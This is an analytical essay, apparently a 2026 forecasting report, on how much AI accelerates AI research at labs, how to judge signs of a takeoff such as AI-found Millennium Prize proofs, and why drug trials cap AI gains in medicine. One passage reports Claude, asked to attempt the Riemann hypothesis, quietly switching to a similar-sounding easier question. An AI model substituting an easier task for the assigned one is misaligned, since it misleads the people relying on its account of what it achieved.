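The uplift depends heavily on *β*. It would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it had taken 70%. It depends much less on how well extra code can replace other work, and Kwa finds an uplift between about 2.75 and 2.9 across most of the plausible range of substitutability. If extra code were a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and an eightfold rise in code would need only about a fourfold gain in coding speed. If it were a poor substitute, they would code much less, but the same rise in code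 would need an enormous gain in speed.

The amount of work in a line of code varies, however. In a METR trial in 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. But the number of lines rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of such a quick rise.

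People are also tempted to write code they hardly need when AI makes it quick to produce. Kwa's colleagues have made diagrams of their own task lists that they would never have programmed by hand. If such a tool would take 25 hours to write by hand and takes one with AI, the speed-up is 25-fold, but the tool may be worth only an hour or two of ordinary work. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic in mid-2026 is about 2.5.

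### The share of tasks that AI completes

Counting finished tasks comes closer to measuring research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Udinmwen (2026) emphasises this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

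Research speed did not double when the agents' share of the work did. Suppose agents did 46% of all research work without taking up any of the researchers' time, and the rest took as long as before. Researchers would then get 1 / (1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as much done as they would without agents, compared with 1.30 times at the March figure, a rise of about 40%. The real gain is probably smaller, because people have to describe the tasks, check the results and fix failures.

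Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate can rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or fall because they have started to delegate harder work, even if the agents have not changed.

In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced.

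OpenAI also tracks how much its agents work. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's use of AI rose from about $600 a day at list prices in August to $2,400 in October. These figures measure effort, so an agent that works all night on a bad idea raises both. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase was not due to agents alone.

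A change in staff habits may be better evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have apparently removed some delays. But OpenAI expects the work agents cannot do to take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

### Controlled trials

To find out what AI adds, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without it. METR tried to measure this between February and June 2025 by randomly assigning experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

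That result is too old to be much of a guide to the AI of late 2026, but it remains the best reason to distrust surveys. METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both estimates are also consistent with AI having no effect.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the second trial unreliable and think it probably understates the benefit of AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these may be the developers it helps most. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once.

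These problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it during an experiment. A trial of short tasks also cannot show whether a company develops better models sooner, since developing a model takes many people months of work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct method is to measure how fast a company's models improve. METR did this for Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's AI for free. It did not ask to try the unreleased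 models and relied on Anthropic's records of them.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's figures may understate its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

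Including recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same, but the recent internal models make that hard to believe. However, adding models can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can have this effect, and it prepares its data in several ways to check for it. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models.

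METR's overall judgment is that speed has roughly doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

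### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because the information could speed up other AI developers.

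That concern is reasonable, but without the estimates of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this.

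Mowshowitz thinks METR published only the case it was allowed to make and that the full evidence is stronger. He wants the US Congress to demand the unredacted report. Because METR's conclusions draw on the redacted evidence, they deserve more weight than the public benchmark data alone would justify. A second team could be given the same access to see whether it would reach the same judgment.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

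If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times as fast, assuming the effects of different causes add. If the effects multiply instead, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributes 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, for a product of 2.

The choice between adding and multiplying matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the inputs:

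| Overall speed-up | AI's share | AI's factor if causes multiply | AI's factor if causes add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.6 |

Redwood Research's rough model shows how much more productive researchers must become to speed up progress by 1.74 times. In the model, an uplift of *U* in labour alone speeds up algorithmic progress by only *U*^0.55. Algorithms supply about two thirds of overall progress, and larger training runs supply the rest. The pace of progress is therefore

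pace = ⅔ · *U*^0.55 + ⅓.

For a pace of 1.74, algorithms must improve 2.11 times as fast to make up for the third that has not sped up. That requires a labour uplift of 2.11^(1/0.55), or about 3.9. A pace of 1.8 requires about 4.2. The table applies the same formula to the figures in the dispute over Anthropic's productivity:

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
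|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for spring 2026 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for mid-2026, from coding agents alone | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double overall progress, in Redwood Research's model | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 40 | Uplift needed for a doubling, according to Anthropic's April statement | 7.61 | 5.41 |

Kwa puts the uplift needed for a doubling lower, at about 3.5, but this is for research speed only and leaves out the contribution of larger training runs.

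By this formula, METR's judgment implies a labour uplift of about four by October, the same figure that Anthropic's staff gave in the spring. This does not prove the staff right, since they were describing an earlier model. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the uplift needed for a pace of 1.74 would range from 12 at an exponent of 0.3 to 2.9 at 0.7. If AI caused only half of the doubling, the uplift needed at an exponent of 0.55 would be 2.4 to 2.8, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

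### Thresholds in company safety policies

Several AI companies have safety policies that set thresholds in advance for when evidence of a dangerous ability should lead to stronger precautions. In August 2026, early tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so the company followed its policy and restricted Astra to more secure research systems. Within a week, the computing power used for such models fell by 59% in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the lost computing time moved to work on other models. A threshold that applies to one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

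Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Anthropic (2023) first released the policy in September 2023 and last revised it in July 2026. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

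Including expected progress lets Anthropic act before a doubling shows up in its data, but it also makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic has met the threshold, even though AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.74.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet think the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

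METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

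Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about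 where Anthropic expects its research to go.

If the July models crossed the threshold, as METR says they may have, the public announcement came almost four months late. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself.

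## Choosing signs of takeoff that outsiders can see

AI companies keep most of the direct evidence of a takeoff private, so outsiders have to judge from events they can see, such as a famous proof, a new drug or a jump in economic growth. An event is a good sign of takeoff only if it is much more likely when AI is speeding up its own development than when it is not, and some impressive events don't meet that test. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared OpenAI's solution of a famous problem in September 2026 to the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess and was no help with AI research.

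### Four tests for a sign

A sign of takeoff needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether it has happened. "AI transforms medicine" has no such rule, but anyone can check whether US regulators approved 100 new drugs in a given year.

A sign also needs a known delay between AI gaining an ability and outsiders seeing the result. Murphy and colleagues cite an average of 10.5 years for a drug to get from its first human trials to US approval. For a mathematical result, the delay can be less than a day. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, and that verification was complete by the next morning.

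The third test is the rate of false alarms, or how often the sign appears without a takeoff. The event may be real but have another cause, or the reports may be wrong. For example, in August 2026 Scientific American explained that AI had not solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it, but Claude soon switched to a similar-sounding question.

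The last quantity is the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the sign during a takeoff divided by the false-alarm rate. A sign that appears 20% of the time without a takeoff has a ratio of at most 5, even if every takeoff produces it. Both chances must cover the same period, because almost any sign becomes likely over a long enough period.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using signs to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means when it happens. Forecasters can use a resolution criterion to settle whether an event happened, but they still have to judge how much it matters. Stating a likelihood ratio makes that judgment explicit.

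### How far a sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a takeoff is under way, which is odds of 1 to 4. Seeing a sign that is four times as likely during a takeoff as without one raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

Suppose 20 of 100 possible worlds have a takeoff and 80 don't. If the sign appears in 80% of the takeoff worlds and 20% of the others, it appears in 16 worlds of each kind, so someone who sees it is equally likely to be in either kind.

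Suppose a slow sign, such as a wave of new medicines, has a 95% chance of being absent early in a takeoff and a 99% chance of being absent if there is no takeoff. If 200 out of 1,000 worlds have a takeoff, the sign is absent in 190 of them and in 792 of the other 800. Its absence lowers the probability of a takeoff from 20% to about 19% (190 / 982), so a lack of new medicines early on is almost no evidence against a takeoff.

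| Sign | Chance of appearing under takeoff | Chance of appearing otherwise | Probability of takeoff if it appears | Probability of takeoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Slow sign | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |

Both signs are informative if they appear, but only the fast one is informative if it doesn't. These percentages are illustrative. Historical data can help estimate false-alarm rates, but nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters have to use models and judgment to estimate the chance of seeing a sign during one.

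Forecasters also have to check whether signs are independent before combining them. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a probability from 20% to 80%. But if both have the same cause, such as AI becoming very good at mathematics, the second adds little evidence.

### A century of progress in a decade

The signs to expect depend on how a takeoff would affect the rest of science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

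The paper estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Suppose that human researchers and AI each did 1 unit of research in one year. If both trends continued, the total would rise from 2 units to about 26 (1.04 + 25) the next year, a 13-fold increase.

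Progress would not become 13 times faster, because more thinking does not create more laboratories or make good ideas easier to find. The step from more thinking to faster progress is the weakest in the argument, although a century of progress in a decade requires progress to be only ten times faster, which leaves room for steeply diminishing returns. The growth rates also date from early 2025, and a shortage of chips or power could lower them before AI matches human researchers.

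The paper predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. Outsiders should therefore expect to see results in mathematics and computing first.

Mathematics advancing before other fields is, by itself, weak evidence of a takeoff. Developers can train AI most easily on problems with checkable answers, so mathematics would probably advance first even if AI never sped up its own development. Much faster progress in fields that depend on experiments would be stronger evidence, because skill at checkable problems would not explain it as easily.

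### LEAP's rapid-progress scenario

The "rapid" scenario that LEAP's panel may choose in December 2030 describes a similar world. Besides very fast research and cancer cures, it includes new energy-storage materials, AI that can write a prize-worthy novel and turn it into a film, and robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. Murphy and colleagues count an ability only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more in computing than the professional's salary for the same time.

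The panel's vote decides how the scenario resolves, but the scenario combines abilities that could arrive years apart. In 2030 the panel may have to classify a world where AI does years of research in weeks but cannot repair a sink. The research abilities are also much more relevant to takeoff than the ability to write a novel. If a takeoff began in 2027, a vote in December 2030 would probably come too late to serve as a warning. Separate questions about each ability, with earlier dates, would work better.

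### Testing an informal checklist

Many lists of signs are much looser. *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists 50 milestones for artificial superintelligence, including a major mathematical proof, a new type of energy, a million humanoid robots at work and AI that can resolve most physical illnesses. Thompson defines superintelligence as expert-level ability in practically any field, which is closer to TED-AI than to AI far beyond human ability.

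The checklist's resolution criteria are weak. A million humanoid robots is a clear threshold, but the checklist doesn't define a "major" proof. Thompson can also mark milestones as partly achieved, and did so in March 2026 for the one on physical illnesses because a technology executive had used AI to help design a cancer vaccine for a dog.

It also doesn't estimate how long each milestone would take to appear after AI gained the ability to achieve it. Some could appear within days, while others, such as settling another planet, would take many years. Faster-than-light travel may be physically impossible, in which case its absence would not be evidence against a takeoff.

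Partial credit also creates false alarms. When Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, Thompson counted this as progress towards AI that repeatedly improves its own code. Thompson also gave partial credit for AI that improves its own hardware, citing a 2022 Nvidia chip with AI-designed circuits, but noted that this was only a narrow ability.

Defining a sign clearly does not by itself make it strong evidence of a takeoff. Thompson separately suggests that a model is probably superintelligent if it scores above 50% on one difficult exam and above 90% on another, and Claude Opus 4.6 met both thresholds in February 2026. Anyone can check the scores, but models would probably have reached them with or without a takeoff. The adoption of universal basic income, another milestone, depends at least as much on politics as on AI.

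The checklist is still useful as a dated record of what AI has done, and some of its milestones become good questions once someone makes them specific. The table compares the signs that people most often suggest or track.

| Sign | Who proposes or tracks it | Expected delay | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Sarma and colleagues | Short inside companies, but outsiders must wait for disclosure | Staff delegating more routine tasks, or generous counting |
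| Famous mathematical problems | Thompson; LEAP | Hours or days for a computer check, years for a prize | AI that is unusually good at checkable problems, human groundwork, or heavy spending on one problem |
| New drugs | Thompson; LEAP | About ten years from the first human trials | Work that began years earlier, or looser approval rules |
| Fusion power | Thompson, as a new type of energy | Years to build and test a plant | Human research already under way |
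| Robots | Thompson; LEAP | Years to build factories and robots | Cheaper parts, subsidies or labour shortages |
| Energy growth | LEAP, as AI's share of US electricity | Years for new power stations, though demand can rise before a takeoff | An investment boom that never leads to a takeoff |
| Output growth | Paul Christiano | Years while businesses adopt AI | Recovery from a recession, or spending on data centres |

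Automated research is the most direct sign in the table but the hardest for outsiders to observe. A published mathematical proof is easy to check, but its connection to AI research is indirect.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

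LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave more than 80%.

Optimists often cited what Google DeepMind's chief executive said in January 2025, that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Sceptics pointed out that only one had been solved in 25 years, and some thought AI would need an entirely new design. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 38% for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Their median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031, and their median date for a solution to the Riemann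 hypothesis was December 2059.

Both dates were far too late. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the proof shows that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

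### Has the forecast come true?

AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in the ordinary sense, but LEAP's question may still resolve as "No" for 2027 because Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to be published in a suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal, then to undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029. Some of LEAP's forecasters gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 partly because of this rule.

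However, LEAP's wording requires a report of a solution and does not mention a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but describes an arduous journey to the "required state of rigorous human understanding". One judge could count this as a credible report, while another could say that the institute has only acknowledged an announcement. A 10% forecast for 2027 could therefore reflect doubts about AI's ability or about how quickly the institute would act.

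The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof. This is a serious concern for mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, but it matters much less for judging what AI can do, because the computer check doesn't depend on anyone understanding the proof.

When people did part of the work, LEAP also requires a majority of five expert mathematicians to agree that AI's part was original and important and that the solution probably needed it. The Riemann proof should pass easily. Navier–Stokes is harder to judge, partly because human mathematicians had done preparatory work. Quanta Magazine traces the growing belief in a singularity to a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on the related Euler equations. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement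 on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI used unpublished work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on the problem for almost a year with Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own attempt in September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on their drafts. If it had, OpenAI's result would be weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, so a panel might find substantial AI assistance either way.

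### What the proofs show about takeoff

Outsiders can learn of mathematical results with very little delay. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Outsiders heard about it three days after the agents finished.

The false-alarm rate depends on what the forecaster compares a takeoff with. If solutions kept arriving at the old rate of one every 25 years, the chance of two in a single year would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two proofs are strong evidence that something has changed in mathematics. But the more plausible alternative to a takeoff is that AI has become extremely good at mathematics without speeding up its own development much, and in that case the proofs would not be surprising.

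LEAP's forecast is not enough to determine the likelihood ratio, even though the event surprised most of the panel. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance to a solution by 2027 and a 20% chance to a takeoff by then. If the expert thought a solution equally likely with or without a takeoff, the ratio is 1, and the probability of takeoff stays at 20% after a solution. If the expert gave a solution a 25% chance with a takeoff and a 6.25% chance without one, the overall forecast is still 10%, but the ratio is 4 and the probability of takeoff rises to 50%. Forecasters would learn more if future surveys asked for both conditional probabilities.

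A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the 2026 proofs, which would raise a 20% probability of takeoff to 33%. The proofs are somewhat more likely under takeoff because AI that speeds up AI research should produce better mathematical models sooner. They also show that sceptics were wrong to think AI of the current kind could not do original work at this level. This matters for AI research because parts of it also have results that a computer can score.

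A proof does not make the next AI model better, however, and it needs no laboratory. A computer can check each step of an AI's proof quickly and exactly, while AI research depends on slower and more expensive experiments. People also chose the Millennium problems decades ago, so solving them is little evidence that AI can decide which research is worth doing. Solving them also would not show whether a shortage of chips would stop a software-only takeoff.

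Cost is another reason for caution, because LEAP's cost limit for an ability does not make clear whether to compare total or hourly cost when thousands of agents share a task. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. That is at least ten times the prize, and far more than a mathematician earns in 88 hours. But if all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, $10 million works out to about $11 per agent per hour.

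A series of results would be a better sign than one famous proof. An independent group could choose 100 open problems in advance, give each new model the same computing budget, and publish the share it solves with computer-checked proofs. The fixed list would prevent companies from announcing only their successes. OpenAI, for example, tried every open Millennium problem in September but announced a solution to only one. The fixed budget would separate the effect of better AI from that of higher spending. Nobody can tell how much each contributed in the three months between Claude giving up on the Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge announcing a proof. But a rising success rate would measure progress only in mathematics, and outsiders would need evidence from AI research itself to tell whether AI had caused the improvement.

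## Judging advances in drug discovery and medicine

AI companies often promise new medicines. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

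The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's prediction begin when powerful AI exists. His definition requires Nobel-level ability, which Anthropic also describes, and AI that can work alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. *The Adolescence of Technology* later repeated this definition. If such AI arrives at the end of 2027, the 5 to 10 years will end between the end of 2032 and the end of 2037, so the lack of new cures in 2026 isn't evidence against the prediction.

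### The case for a compressed century

Many biologists see AI as a way to analyse data and point out that it can't make bad data good. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, telling people or lab robots how to run them, and inventing new ways to measure what happens in cells.

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers limits how often these discoveries happen. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit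 genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could work on many at once. Amodei guesses that they would come at least ten times as often.

Part of this evidence comes from hindsight. Amodei also notes that successful projects were often small ones that few had thought promising, but people forget the unpromising projects that failed. The history of successes therefore can't show how many attempts each one took or how much lab time the failures used.

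Suppose that major discoveries account for exactly half of progress in biology and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves add together, progress is 5.5 times as fast. If each discovery needs an equal amount of slower work before it is useful, progress is only 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.8 times as fast. To get a tenfold speed-up, Amodei has to assume that the slower work speeds up as well, which is hardest to defend for clinical trials.

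### Why trials are slow

Amodei accepts that intelligence can't remove every delay. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, although he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. A fixed delay limits how soon the first results arrive without limiting how many projects can run at once.

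He blames some of the slowness of trials on bureaucracy and much of it on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they plainly worked.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about

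*n* = 21 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group, where *δ* is the average benefit and *σ* is how much patients vary. A drug with a benefit of 0.2*σ* needs 525 patients per group. One that is four times as effective needs 33.

Even a very effective drug must be tested on many patients to rule out rare side effects. If none of 33 patients has a particular side effect, as many as 9% of future patients could still have it. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients. A trial must also last long enough for the disease to change. Amodei notes that this is particularly difficult for drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades.

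A more basic problem for drug developers is that a well-designed molecule fails if it acts on the wrong part of the disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a paper about a drug designed with AI, notes that earlier targets for the same lung disease had not led to effective treatments. Developers usually discover such a mistake only when patients take the drug. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately what will happen in people. That would solve the problem, but researchers would first have to check the predictions against the results of human trials.

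Some readers of the essay make the opposite criticism, that AI could far surpass human researchers and find ways around delays that now look fixed. This is possible, but it makes the prediction harder to test because nobody can say in advance what those ways would be.

### From target to approval

Making a drug starts with a *target*, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. Chemists then design a molecule that changes what the target does, and they make and test variants until one is good enough to be a *preclinical candidate*. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, puts the traditional time for this early work at two and a half to four years. Next come safety tests in animals and three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the following figures, which it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

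| Phase | People | Question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in more people? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that 6 to 7% of drugs that enter human trials complete phase 3 successfully. The developer then applies for approval, and the regulator reviews the evidence.

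The phases in the table add up to about seven years at most, but Murphy and colleagues cite an average of 10.5 years from the first human trials to US approval. Review accounts for some of the difference, and planning, raising money and recruiting patients between phases probably account for much of the rest. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives a total of up to 15 years and a cost of up to $2.6 billion.

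### How much time AI can save

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with five before human trials, six in trials and one in review. If AI cuts the first five years to one, the total falls to eight, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI designed the perfect molecule instantly, trials and review would still take seven years, limiting the speed-up to about 1.7 times. With the 10.5-year average for trials and review, the same cut from five years to one would reduce the total from 15.5 years to 11.5, a speed-up of 1.35 times.

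| Change | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year | 12 years | 1 |
| Faster discovery | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Faster discovery, and review in half the time | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Faster discovery, and trials in half the time | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Shorter trials help far more than faster review. Amodei's scenario goes beyond any row in the table, requiring about one year from start to finish for each drug and "a few tries" at each problem. At eight years per drug, a decade is too short to complete one attempt, use its results to design a second drug, and finish testing that one. So the compressed century depends at least as much on shortening trials as on scientific discoveries.

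A higher success rate would increase the number of new drugs without shortening any single trial. If phase 2 success doubled from 33% to 66% and nothing else changed, about 13 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would succeed instead of about six. Raising phase 1 success from 70% to 90% would add only about two successes per 100. The increase would come late, because the drugs regulators approve in a given year entered trials many years earlier. If AI tripled the number of drugs entering trials in 2028 and doubled their chance of success, approvals would eventually rise sixfold. But with seven years of trials and review, the rise would not begin until 2035.

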